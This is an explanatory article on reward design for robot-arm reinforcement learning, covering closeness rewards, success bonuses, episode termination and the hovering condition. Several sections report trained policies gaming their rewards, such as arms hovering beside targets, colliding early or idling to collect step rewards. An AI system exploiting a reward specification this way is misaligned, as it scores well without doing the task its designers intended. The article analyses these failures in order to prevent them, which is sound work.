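# Step rewards and terminal rewards in robot manipulation: shaping without exploitable incentives

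## How a robot arm learns to reach from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Robotics researchers use it to train arms to reach, push and grasp. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that might learn to put away a mug by earning positive rewards for actions that bring it closer to the sink and negative rewards for failures such as breaking it.

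Designers who train a robot arm from rewards usually combine two kinds. The arm receives a step reward at every control step, for instance a small amount for being near the target. It receives a terminal reward once, on the transition that ends the episode in success or failure. Training pushes the arm towards whatever behaviour collects the most total reward, which may not be what the designer intended. Under some combinations, an arm collects more reward by hovering beside the target than by touching it. The designer therefore needs extra rewards that help the arm learn without giving it an incentive to do something other than succeed.

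### A gripper half a metre from its target

Reaching is the simplest manipulation task. In a simple example, a gripper starts 0.50 m from a target point. At each control step it can move up to 0.02 m in any direction, and it succeeds when it comes within 0.02 m of the target. The shortest route therefore takes (0.50 − 0.02) / 0.02 = 24 steps.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting distance | 0.50 m |
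| Largest move per step | 0.02 m |
| Success | within 0.02 m of the target; ends the episode |
| Shortest route | 24 steps |
| Discount factor γ | 0.99 |
| Time limit | 200 steps |
| Success bonus B | 1 unless stated |

The state is the information about the situation that matters for what happens next, which here is the gripper's position relative to the target. An action is one command, which here is a small displacement of the gripper. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a set of simulated robotics problems. In one of them, FetchReach, the program similarly commands gripper movements in Cartesian coordinates 25 times a second. Other set-ups control the joints directly. In *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, Weihing and Eivazi (2026) trained arms whose actions were target angles for the joints or changes to the current angles. This is harder because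 the arm can then collide with itself.

A policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action, so the arm keeps trying different actions while it learns. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position to the end.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

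G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ sets how much less a delayed reward is worth. At 0.99, each step of delay reduces the reward's value by one per cent. Suppose the arm receives the bonus of 1 on success and nothing otherwise. The direct route collects the bonus on the 24th transition, and since the first transition carries no discount, the return is 0.99²³, or about 0.794. If the gripper wanders and arrives on step 100, the return is 0.370. If it arrives on the last permitted step, the return is 0.135, and if it never arrives, the return is zero. A reward for success alone therefore ranks fast policies above slow ones, so the designer doesn't need to add a separate reward for speed.

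The value function gives the return that a policy can expect from each state onwards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes it as

V_π(s) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ],

where π is the policy and E denotes an average over whatever is random. For the policy that heads straight at the target, the value is 0.794 at the start, 0.895 at a distance of 0.26 m, and 1 at 0.04 m, a single move from success. The value climbs all along the route even though every reward before the last is zero.

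These values are unknown when training begins, so a second neural network, the critic, learns to estimate them. In its simplest form, the training algorithm adds the reward that followed an action to γ times the critic's estimate for the new state, then compares the total with the critic's estimate for the old state. The algorithm makes the action more probable if the total is higher, meaning the action went better than expected, and less probable if it is lower. When the critic is accurate, the average of this difference is the action's advantage. At the start of the worked example, for an arm that otherwise follows the direct route, a step straight towards the target has an advantage of zero, a step spent standing still has an advantage of about −0.008, and a full step in the wrong direction has an advantage of about −0.016. The errors of a half-trained critic can easily be larger than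 these differences.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward indicates only whether the arm has succeeded. The bonus of 1 in the worked example is sparse, and so is the FetchReach reward, which is 0 when the gripper is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. The arm receives the FetchReach reward at every step, but its value is the same everywhere outside that range. A dense reward varies from state to state, so it indicates whether the arm is doing better or worse long before it succeeds. *AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests policies on many different robot bodies, uses a typical dense reward for reaching. Its main terms are the negative of the distance to the goal and an extra 1.0 whenever the arm is within a set threshold of the goal.

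A dense reward is attractive because, without one, the arm has to reach the target by luck first. Until it does, every reward is zero, so the critic learns only that all states are worth zero, and no action looks better than any other.

An untrained gripper rarely reaches a small target in three dimensions by chance. Suppose it takes a full 0.02 m step in a new random direction each time. Most of the steps cancel out, so its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 200 steps, that distance is about 0.28 m, little more than half the way to the target. The gripper must also arrive at the right spot, and the success zone has only (0.02 / 0.50)³, or about one part in 16,000, of the volume of a sphere that reaches from the start to the target. Treating the motion as diffusion gives a rough estimate of one success in 10,000 episodes, or about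 two million control steps before the first reward.

Weihing and Eivazi tested a simulated industrial arm with random starting poses and targets spread over its whole reach. A random policy touched a 1 cm target in 0.006% of 125-step episodes, or about once every two million steps. The policy they trained on a sparse reward never learned the task. With a dense reward that rises exponentially as the gripper nears the target, the trained arm reached the target in about 96% of episodes.

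*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares sparse and dense rewards on a simulated arm with two joints. The sparse reward was −1 at every step until the fingertip came to rest inside the target. The dense reward was the negative of the distance to the target at each step outside it, and 1 at each step inside. The arm learned faster with the dense reward, but across 30 training runs of each kind, the policies trained on the sparse reward ended up better. They reached the target in about a third of the time on the easy variant and about half the time on the hard one. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the dense episodes always ran for 1,000 steps while the sparse ones ended at the goal, but it is still evidence that a reward can speed up learning and produce a worse policy.

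The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a sparse reward can work when the untrained policy often reaches the goal by chance. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of these chance successes predicts well whether sparse training will work, and they judged about ten in 20,000 steps to be enough. That is one per 2,000 steps, a thousand times the rate that Weihing and Eivazi recorded for their random policy. By the estimate above, the gripper in the worked example succeeds far less often than that, so it needs more than a sparse reward.

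### How an episode ends

An episode can end because the task is over or because time has run out. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, calls the first termination and the second truncation. Termination depends on the state the arm has reached and usually means success or failure. In the worked example, the episode terminates if the arm comes within 0.02 m of the target and is truncated at the 200-step limit.

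The critic's training should treat termination and truncation differently. After a termination there are no further rewards, so the value of what follows is exactly zero. After a truncation the arm could have carried on, so the algorithm should use the critic's own estimate of the rewards it would have received. For example, a gripper that is 0.10 m from the target at the time limit is four steps from success, and under a good policy its state is worth about 0.970. An algorithm that treats the cut-off as a termination uses zero instead, which trains the critic to assign no value to a promising position. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports an experiment in which this mistake kept a simple table-based learner from finding the policy that is best when time is unlimited.

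The designer chooses whether success ends the episode. In the benchmark by Parakh and colleagues, a pushing episode stops as soon as the block crosses the line, but a reaching episode runs for a fixed time because the arm often arrives too fast to stop at once. Weihing and Eivazi also let reaching episodes continue, because a single touch may be luck. In the worked example, the gripper's episode ends on success, so the arm can't collect any further step rewards.

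### Adding to a reward without changing the task

The base reward defines the task. Here it is B on success and zero otherwise. A shaping reward is anything the designer adds to the base reward to speed up learning, such as a small reward for each centimetre the arm moves closer to the target. The algorithm trains only on the sum of the two, so it cannot separate them.

For the designer's purpose, two rewards are equivalent if they rank policies in the same order by expected return. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that comparing reward values directly is a poor way to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Multiplying a reward by a million changes its values greatly but leaves the ranking the same, while a very small reward and its negative have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite orders. The whole ranking is worth preserving, not just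 the top policy, because training rarely reaches the exact optimum and the order of the other good policies influences where it stops.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. With a bonus of 10 instead of 1, the direct route earns 7.94 and the 100-step route earns 3.70, the same ratio as before. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that rescaling leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the dynamics of the environment. But if a designer raises the success bonus and leaves the step rewards alone, the ranking may change.

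Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is optimal. If all episodes have the same length, the constant shifts every return equally and the ranking of policies stays the same. But if success ends the episode, a slow policy receives the constant more times than one that succeeds quickly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) notes that shaping rewards in general can change the optimal policy unless they are potential-based, meaning that they come from differences in a number attached to each state.

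Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming, also called reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In such cases the algorithm works correctly, finding a policy that scores highly under the reward it was given, and the fault lies in how the designer specified that reward.

Such a mismatch can lead to over-optimisation during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training language models, uses the term for cases where optimising a stand-in for the true objective first improves performance on the true objective and then worsens it. Not every flawed stand-in has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is wrong by the same amount for every output and therefore still ranks the outputs correctly. In a reaching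 task, a shaping reward that guides the arm towards the target might make successes more common at first, then less common as the arm learns that staying near the target earns more reward than reaching it.

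## Step rewards for being close to the target

At every control step, the arm receives a closeness reward based on its current distance d from the target. Designers use a few different formulas for this reward, and the choice affects where in the workspace the arm can learn and which of two imperfect policies receives more reward. To separate the effect of the formula from the effect of termination, suppose for now that every episode runs for the full 200 steps, even after the gripper reaches the target.

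### Four common formulas

The simplest closeness reward is the negative distance to the target, −d. The Farama Foundation's Gymnasium library uses it in Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, and subtracts a penalty for large actions. With distances in metres, moving the gripper 0.02 m closer to the target raises −d by 0.02, wherever the gripper starts.

The negative squared distance, −d², is steep far from the target and nearly flat close to it. It seems to be rarely used alone in manipulation. *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that mixed d² with √(c + d²), where c is a constant and d is a distance between learned features of camera images. When c is small, the square root behaves like plain distance until d is very small, so the mixture still has a slope at short distances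 where d² alone is nearly flat.

The formula 1/(1 + d²) turns the distance d to the target into a score between 0 and 1. *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues, 2023) used a weighted version to train a seven-joint arm to reach a target.

The reward 1 − tanh(10d) also lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 at the target and almost 0 beyond about 0.3 m, because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, used it for reaching in robosuite, a widely used manipulation simulator, with a constant reward of 1 within 0.03 m of the target.

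The table gives the increase in each reward when the gripper takes one full step towards the target.

| Reward | Range | Gain at 0.50 m | Gain at 0.10 m | Gain at 0.04 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −d | 0 downwards, no lower bound | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| −d² | 0 downwards, no lower bound | 0.020 | 0.0036 | 0.0012 |
| 1/(1 + d²) | 0 to 1 | 0.013 | 0.0035 | 0.0012 |
| 1 − tanh(10d) | 0 to 1 | 0.00004 | 0.098 | 0.183 |

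At the starting position, a step forward under 1 − tanh(10d) gains about 0.00004, far too little to stand out from the errors of a half-trained critic. This reward is useful only once the gripper has wandered much closer. Inside about 0.18 m it is steeper than −d, and over the last few centimetres it gives by far the strongest signal of the four. The two formulas with d² guide the gripper well across the workspace, but they give almost the same reward for stopping 0.04 m away as for stopping on the target.

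A steep reward also magnifies errors in the measured distance. Luo and colleagues estimated a block's position from a single camera, with a mean error of about 1.4 cm. Near the target, 1 − tanh(10d) changes by about 0.1 per centimetre, so a 1.4 cm error can shift the reward by up to 0.14 out of a maximum of 1. In their reaching experiment, arms trained on this noisy reward throughout finished with a return about 10 points lower than arms that switched to a sparse reward partway through. But both groups succeeded in close to 100% of test episodes, and each group had only three training runs.

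### How the formula ranks imperfect policies

In open space, the best policy under all four rewards is to go straight to the target and stay there. The rewards differ in how they rank the imperfect policies that training usually produces.

Suppose policy A stops the gripper on the target in 90% of episodes and 0.50 m away in the other 10%. Policy B always stops it 0.04 m from the target, just outside the success zone, so it never succeeds. Most designers would prefer A. The next table shows the average reward per step that each policy earns after the gripper stops. The last column shows how far from the target B would have to stop the gripper to earn the same reward as A.

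| Reward | Policy A | Policy B | Higher | Resting distance at which B ties with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −d | −0.050 | −0.040 | B | 0.050 m |
| −d² | −0.025 | −0.0016 | B | 0.158 m |
| 1/(1 + d²) | 0.980 | 0.998 | B | 0.143 m |
| 1 − tanh(10d) | 0.900 | 0.620 | A | 0.010 m |

Under −d, a gripper at 0.50 m loses 12.5 times as much reward as one at 0.04 m, so a 10% chance of the larger loss is worse on average than a certainty of the smaller one. Squaring the distance raises that ratio to 156 and increases policy B's advantage. Under 1 − tanh(10d), the ratio is only 2.6, so policy A scores higher. The reward has already fallen most of the way at 0.10 m, so a complete miss loses little more than a near miss.

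The last column gives the distance from the target at which B ties with A. With 1 − tanh(10d), this distance is 0.010 m, which is inside the success zone, so a policy that always stops short of success cannot beat A, which succeeds 90% of the time. With −d, a policy that always stops between 0.02 m and 0.05 m from the target beats A without ever succeeding.

This comes more from the formula's length scale than from the choice of function. With d in metres, 1/(1 + d²) falls to half its maximum at 1 m, twice the gripper's starting distance. If the designer measures distance in units of 0.1 m, the same formula gives A about 0.90 and B about 0.86, and the order reverses. The scale should be comparable to the precision the task requires, but a short scale weakens the signal at the start.

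Another remedy is to increase the reward inside the success zone. The simulator robopal has a two-armed reaching task whose reward is the square of 1/(1 + d²), doubled within 0.02 m of the target. With this reward, policy A gets about 1.86 per step and policy B about 1.00. Adding 1 to a reward of −d inside the success zone has a similar effect, giving A 0.85 and B −0.04.

A bonus of this kind changes the ranking but gives no guidance outside the zone, so the arm still has to find it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks in the Neurorobotics Platform*, Szép, Lauenburg and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated arm a reward of −d outside a threshold and 1 inside it. The target appeared at a random place on a table, and the arm had one movement per episode. With two of the training algorithms they wrote themselves, the arm learned to put its hand near the middle of the table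 wherever the target was. They report that such positions maximised the average reward. This can be true only among policies that ignore the target, because an arm that reached it every time would receive 1 per episode. The arm had learned to behave like policy B, even though accurate reaching would have received the highest reward.

### When a closeness reward is sound

Under certain conditions, a policy earns the highest return from a closeness reward by reaching the target and staying there. After t steps, no policy can have brought the gripper closer than 0.50 − 0.02t metres to the target. A policy that takes the direct route matches this minimum at every step until the gripper arrives, then keeps the distance at zero. It therefore earns the highest possible reward at every step, and so the highest return. This holds for any reward that falls as distance grows, and for any discount factor.

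A step reward for being close to the target requires a fixed episode length, so success must not end the episode. Otherwise, a gripper that collects a positive reward at every step might collect more in total by hovering just outside the target than by reaching it.

Some reaching tasks meet these requirements by design. According to the Farama Foundation's *Reach*, the arm in FetchReach has to hold its position at the target indefinitely, so arriving does not complete the task. UniROS's *VX300S — Reach* describes a task for a small arm in which reaching the goal ends the episode only under the sparse reward. Under the other reward setting, the episode continues until its limit, 100 steps by default.

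The reward must also be highest at the state the designer wants. This is automatic for a gripper with a known target position, but requires care when a neural network estimates the distance. Alakuijala and colleagues trained such a network on videos of people handling objects. It sometimes estimated a positive distance from the goal image to that same image, because many clips continued after the person had finished. The researchers subtracted this offset from the estimated distances and set negative results to zero, so that no other state could receive a higher reward than the goal. They also considered basing the reward on the change in distance at each step, but found that using the distance itself worked better, possibly because it was less noisy.

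Sometimes the reward should be highest at a point near the object rather than at the object itself. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pull_cube*, the arm has to pull a cube across a table, and the reaching reward depends on the distance to a point just behind the cube, where the gripper needs to be. The desired state may also include more than a position. NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Results*, part of a tutorial on training an arm to reach, describes a trained arm that moved to the right point but did not turn to match the target's orientation. The reward measured only position, and the tutorial's remedy is a separate term for orientation. Aljalbout and colleagues rewarded slower joint movement within a small radius around the goal, so the arm received more reward for stopping at the goal than for passing through it.

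### An obstacle in front of the target

The argument for the direct route assumes that the gripper can get as close as possible now without making it harder to get closer later. That assumption can fail when there is an obstacle. Suppose a flat plate stands across the straight path, 0.10 m in front of the target, and extends 0.20 m to each side. The gripper advances until it touches the plate, where it earns 0.238 per step under 1 − tanh(10d). To get around the plate, it must first move away from the target.

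To get past, the gripper must slide 0.20 m sideways, which takes 10 steps. At the edge it is 0.224 m from the target, earns only 0.023, and needs 11 more steps to reach the target. For the first 16 steps of this detour, it earns less per step than it would have by staying still. Its total reward overtakes the stationary gripper's only at the 22nd step.

With most of a 200-step episode remaining, the detour is a much better policy than pressing against the plate. The reward therefore ranks the two behaviours correctly, but the arm may never learn the detour. Once it has learned to press against the plate, a sideways step followed by its usual behaviour earns slightly less than the usual behaviour alone, so the training algorithm makes that step less likely. The arm would have to take many such steps in a row by chance to reach the higher reward. Pressing against the plate is therefore a local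 optimum, meaning that every small change makes the policy worse even though a very different policy would be better.

Changing the reward formula does not remove this local maximum. Any reward that depends only on straight-line distance, and falls as that distance grows, is lower at the edge of the plate than at its centre. The formula affects the depth of this dip, but the dip is caused by measuring distance in a straight line. Distance measured along the shortest collision-free path would keep decreasing all the way around the plate.

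### What current simulators use

The tanh form is common in the manipulation simulators researchers use in 2026, but they differ in its length scale, the terms that accompany it and what happens on success.

robosuite gives the arm between 0 and 1 for reaching the cube in its lifting task, with further rewards for grasping and lifting, and then rescales the total so that its maximum is 1. By default, every episode lasts exactly as many steps as the designer sets, so lifting the cube early does not cut the rewards short. Zhu, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *robosuite*, tested all nine of the simulator's original tasks with 500-step episodes, which puts the upper limit on the undiscounted return at 500. An arm could earn that much only by being in a state of success from the first step to the last, so even a perfect policy scores somewhat less.

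Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's framework for robot learning, combines a linear term with a tanh term. NVIDIA's *Custom Reward Functions* explains that the tanh term has a larger gradient than the linear one as the error approaches zero, which speeds up learning of the final approach. With the weights that the tutorial uses, the position reward is

−0.2d + 0.1 (1 − tanh(10d)).

At 0.50 m from the target, moving 0.02 m closer raises the reward by 0.004, almost all of it from the linear term. At 0.10 m, the same step raises it by about 0.014, 70% of it from the tanh term. The combined reward therefore gives a usable signal over the whole route, and policy A still scores higher than policy B, 0.080 to 0.054.

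Isaac Lab's *Training a Reach Policy for Real Robot Deployment* uses the same approach for industrial arms but replaces tanh with an exponential term. It measures the distance between virtual markers on the arm's end and matching markers on the target, so one number reflects both position and orientation. An episode lasts 12 seconds, or 720 steps, and the target moves every four seconds whether or not the arm has reached it.

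*Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (2024) introduced the simulator ManiSkill3, which uses a longer length scale. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* defines the reaching reward as 1 − tanh(5d). At 0.50 m, a step forward gains about 0.003, about 66 times as much as under 1 − tanh(10d). Policy A still earns more than B, with 0.90 compared to B's 0.80. To tie, B would have to rest just inside the 0.02 m success zone.

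ManiSkill's default reward is dense, and the designer divides it by its largest possible value. According to ManiSkill's *Introduction to Task Building*, the simulator also marks an episode as terminated when the arm succeeds or fails. If a training program stops the episode at that signal, the fixed-length condition no longer holds. SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a related simulator, uses 1 − tanh(10d) and adds a reward of 100 when the episode is done.

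## Terminal rewards: how large the success bonus must be

Many training set-ups end the episode as soon as the arm succeeds, so the arm loses the step rewards it could have collected by staying near the target. The success bonus B must exceed that loss, and with a typical closeness reward, a bonus of 1 is far too small.

### When waiting pays more than finishing

Suppose the gripper is one move from success, and waiting there pays r per step. If it finishes now, it receives B. If it waits n steps and then finishes, it receives

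r + γr + … + γⁿ⁻¹r + γⁿB = r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿB.

Finishing now is better if B is larger than this sum. Moving γⁿB to the other side gives B(1 − γⁿ) > r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), and the factor 1 − γⁿ cancels:

B > r/(1 − γ).

This is the hovering condition. It doesn't contain n, so the same threshold applies whether the delay is one step or a hundred. Written as (1 − γ)B > r, it compares what the arm loses and gains by waiting one step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the arm loses 1% of the bonus and gains r.

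With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, delaying success by one step reduces the return by 0.01. Under the closeness reward 1 − tanh(10d), the gripper earns more than that per step anywhere within about 0.26 m of the target. At 0.04 m it earns 0.62 per step, so the bonus must exceed 62. Just outside the 0.02 m success zone it earns 0.80, so the bonus must exceed 80. Since this reward never exceeds 1, a bonus of 100 is safe at any distance. The SAPIEN tutorial's bonus of 100 equals this bound for step rewards up to 1. At a discount factor of 0.995, the bound would be 200.

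These thresholds assume that B is the only reward on the final transition. If that transition also includes the usual step reward, B can be smaller by that amount, which here is less than 1.

With a success bonus of 1, a gripper that takes the direct route and finishes earns about 2.6 over the episode, while one that stops at 0.04 m and hovers until the time limit earns about 42.7.

A time limit keeps the arm from hovering forever, but it may not lower the threshold. When the gripper first reaches 0.04 m, 177 steps remain. The table shows how much reward the arm can earn from that point.

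| Success bonus | Finish at once | Wait, then finish on the last step | Never finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| 55 | 55 | 60.8 | 51.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 68.5 | 51.5 |

A bonus of 55 is enough to make finishing at once better than never finishing, but finishing on the last step is better still, so the threshold stays at 62. A penalty for running out of time would not change this, because an arm that finishes on the last step avoids it.

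A policy can time its finish this precisely only if it observes how many steps remain, but it can still gain by delaying without that information. With a bonus of 55, a gripper that has a 5% chance of entering the success zone at each step earns about 56.1 on average, compared with 55 for entering immediately. If the algorithm correctly treats the time limit as a truncation, the critic estimates the value of hovering as if it could continue forever, which gives the full 62.

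Without discounting, no finite bonus is large enough to make finishing sooner better than waiting. The bonus is worth the same however late it comes, so waiting 176 steps at 0.04 m adds 109 to the return. A larger bonus only increases the incentive to finish before time runs out.

Researchers have seen this kind of behaviour in practice. *Dejavu* (2025) describes a method that rewards a robot at each step for visual similarity to a retrieved past experience. The robot could keep "vibrating in place" in a similar-looking pose, so the full method penalises idling and long episodes. Without the idling penalties, the trained policy succeeded about as often but took noticeably longer, which fits an arm that delays finishing the task but still collects its bonus.

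In *Sight Over Site* (2025), a robot learned to move to a position from which it could inspect a target. It received 10 for success, −10 for any other ending and −0.05 per step, plus a reward for facing the target. The robot exploited the facing reward by standing still while facing the target. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 10 is worth more than waiting indefinitely only if the net reward per step is less than 0.1.

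### When ending early pays more than succeeding

With a step reward of −d, r is negative, so any bonus satisfies the hovering condition and the arm never gains by hovering. But every step also lowers the total reward, so the arm can gain by ending the episode in any way available, including failure.

Suppose a collision ends the episode, and the gripper starts right beside an obstacle. The penalty at each step is the distance remaining after the move. On the direct route, the penalties are 0.48, 0.46, and so on down to 0.02, which total about 5.6 after discounting. Colliding on the first step gives a total penalty of about 0.5.

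| Behaviour | Return with B = 1 |
|---|---|
| Collide on the first step | −0.5 |
| Take the direct route and succeed | −4.8 |
| Stand still for 200 steps | −43.3 |

Colliding gives the highest return of the three. For success to give a higher return, the discounted bonus must exceed the difference in penalties, so 0.794B must be greater than about 5.1, which means B must be greater than about 6.4. If the obstacle is five steps away, the total penalty for colliding is about 2.5, and a bonus of 3.9 is enough.

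A bonus just above 6.4 makes the direct route the best policy, but an untrained arm hasn't learned that route yet. If it drifts around its starting position for the whole episode, it loses about 43. A collision gives a much better return than that, so the arm may learn to collide before it has ever reached the target.

### The same biases in imitation learning

In imitation learning, the designer provides demonstrations of the task instead of a reward. One family of methods trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that an action came from the demonstrations. A formula then turns D into a step reward, which is higher when the arm's behaviour resembles the demonstrations.

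Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the sign of this reward can matter as much as what the discriminator has learned. The common formula −log(1 − D) is always positive, while log D is always negative. Because the algorithm implicitly assigns zero reward after the episode ends, positive rewards encourage the agent to prolong the episode and negative rewards encourage it to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

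Kostrikov and colleagues give a small example of survival bias. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before going to the goal. The step back earns almost nothing because the expert never took it, but the imitator collects the reward for the first move twice. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns more only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. A fully trained discriminator would set it at about 63%, so the loop earns more reward.

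The researchers showed how strong the bias can be using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task rewards it for staying upright. They trained it with a discriminator that always returned 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score.

The same formula failed on a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible. Even with 600 human demonstrations, the arm did not learn to copy the expert.

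A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training the imitator's clumsy behaviour is easy for the discriminator to classify, so the rewards are mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that imitators then often end their episodes early.

The solution was to also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends. If that reward is rₐ per step forever, ending the episode adds γrₐ/(1 − γ) to the return. This is a terminal reward that grows with the discount factor in the same way as the hovering threshold. With this correction, the Kuka arm quickly learned from the demonstrations.

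The method gives every episode that ends in success or failure the same final state. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* argues that this can hinder learning when only some endings complete the task.

### Remedies and their costs

Designers can remove these incentives in several ways, but some remedies work against only one of them.

| Remedy | Prevents hovering | Prevents early failure | Main cost |
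|---|---|---|---|
| Larger success bonus | Yes, above r/(1 − γ) | Yes, if large enough | Drowns out smaller rewards |
| Failure penalty | No | Yes, if large enough | Discourages risky but necessary moves |
| No termination on success | Yes, if reward is highest at the target | Only if failure does not end the episode either | Longer episodes |
| Success paid at every step | Yes, if success pays more than waiting | Helps, by making success worth more | The arm must be able to stay in the success state |
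| Step rewards that are never positive | Yes | No, and may make it worse | Needs a bonus or penalty to deter failure |

A larger bonus is the simplest change. With a bonus of 100, each step of delay reduces the bonus's value by about 1, as much as the largest possible closeness reward. A penalty of 0.01 for jerky movement then has little influence if moving smoothly takes even one step longer. The jump from step rewards below 1 to a bonus of 100 can also make the critic harder to train.

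A failure penalty F directly discourages ending the episode early. With a step reward of −d and a success bonus of 1, a penalty of about 4.3 makes the direct route better than an immediate collision. To make a collision worse than standing still forever at 0.50 m, the penalty must be about 0.50/(1 − γ) = 50.

Such a large penalty can make the arm avoid the target. Suppose the last move has a probability p of causing a collision. Hovering at 0.04 m forever gives a return of −4 under −d, so with a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 50, attempting the move is better only if (1 − p) − 50p > −4. The arm should keep hovering if p exceeds about 10%. With a penalty of 5, the limit would be about 83%.

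Making the step reward non-positive removes the incentive to hover. For example, the designer can subtract 1 from 1 − tanh(10d), which leaves −tanh(10d). The step rewards then total about −19 on the direct route and about −1 for an immediate collision, so the bonus must exceed about 22.7 for success to score higher than colliding. This is well below the 62 needed before the subtraction. It is above the 6.4 needed with −d because −tanh(10d) is close to −1 at each step over most of the route.

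#### Letting the episode continue

If success doesn't end the episode, the gripper gains nothing by staying outside the target, but each attempt takes longer. In the worked example, the gripper would hold still for 176 of its 200 steps. These extra steps may matter little in simulation, but on a real robot they take up time that could be used for new attempts.

The AnyBody benchmark uses different rules for its two tasks. In the pushing task, a block starts more than 15 cm to one side of a centre line, and the arm must push it until its centre is 20 cm past the line on the other side. Parakh and colleagues end the episode at that point because success is easy to detect and further steps would serve no purpose. At each step, the arm receives a penalty equal to the block's distance from the goal, and it receives a single bonus on success. Since the distance term is never positive, the arm gains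 nothing by stalling and can end the penalty early only by completing the task.

Reaching episodes run for a fixed time because the arm often arrives too fast to stop. If episodes ended on arrival, a brief touch would count as much as a controlled stop. With a fixed length, the arm receives the extra reward at every step it spends near the target, which gives it an incentive to stay there.

Very short episodes avoid the problem. In Szép and colleagues' table-top experiment, each episode consisted of one movement, so the arm could neither wait for more reward nor escape later penalties.

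#### Paying for success at every step

Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, studied hovering in spacecraft docking, where a craft must hold a precise position for 100 consecutive steps. They proved that if hovering earns a reward of R per step, and entering the goal ends all reward and gives no success bonus, then entering loses γR/(1 − γ), so hovering is a local optimum.

Safety rules strengthened the incentive to wait outside the goal. The baseline method reduces all future reward whenever the craft breaks a rule, as if the episode had ended with some probability. Because the speed limit applies close to the goal, entering the goal is riskier than waiting outside. If every step inside the goal carried a 30% chance of ending the episode in this way, reward there would be worth only 2.3% of the same reward outside.

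Arora and colleagues added a success reward of 1 for every step within the docking tolerances. A separate critic estimates the value of this reward, without the reductions for broken rules. In simulation with a small satellite, the baseline entered the docking corridor in 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. The new method completed the task in 79.4% of episodes, but compliance with the safety rules fell slightly, from 0.971 to 0.945.

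If the craft could stay docked forever, this reward would be worth 1/(1 − γ), more than hovering whenever R is below 1. But the episode resets after the 100-step hold, which lowers the limit on R to 0.64 in the worst case. The step rewards used were at most 0.099, well below that limit.

With the gripper's closeness reward, the margin over hovering would be much smaller. Holding the target for 100 steps at 1 per step earns 63.4. Hovering at 0.04 m for the rest of the episode earns 51.5, but hovering just outside the success zone earns about 67, more than holding the target does. Rewarding success at every step therefore works reliably only if the hold is long enough or the closeness reward is small.

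### Terminal rewards in recent robot training

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use no closeness reward. They start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Researchers first train it on human demonstrations, so it often succeeds at a task before reinforcement learning begins. A sparse reward can therefore work on tasks where it would fail with an untrained model.

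| Work | Step reward | On success | On failure | Judge of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP (2025) | −1 | 0 | −C_fail | Human |
| RL Token (2026) | 0 | 1 | 0 | Human |
| BEE (2026), three of four tasks | 0 | 1 | 0 | Human, by pressing a button |

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained real robots on four precise tasks, including fastening zip ties and plugging in cables. Under their reward, a robot earns nothing by waiting and no more by failing early than by failing late. On a difficult screw-insertion task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%.

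*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward and ended the episode on success. In one task, a real robot had to hang a snack package on a rack. The starting policy never succeeded, so the sparse reward alone would have given it nothing to learn from. A human operator took over when the robot was about to fail, and after training the policy succeeded in 85% of attempts. For aligning a cloth with a frame, *BEE* instead rewarded increases in a measure of alignment.

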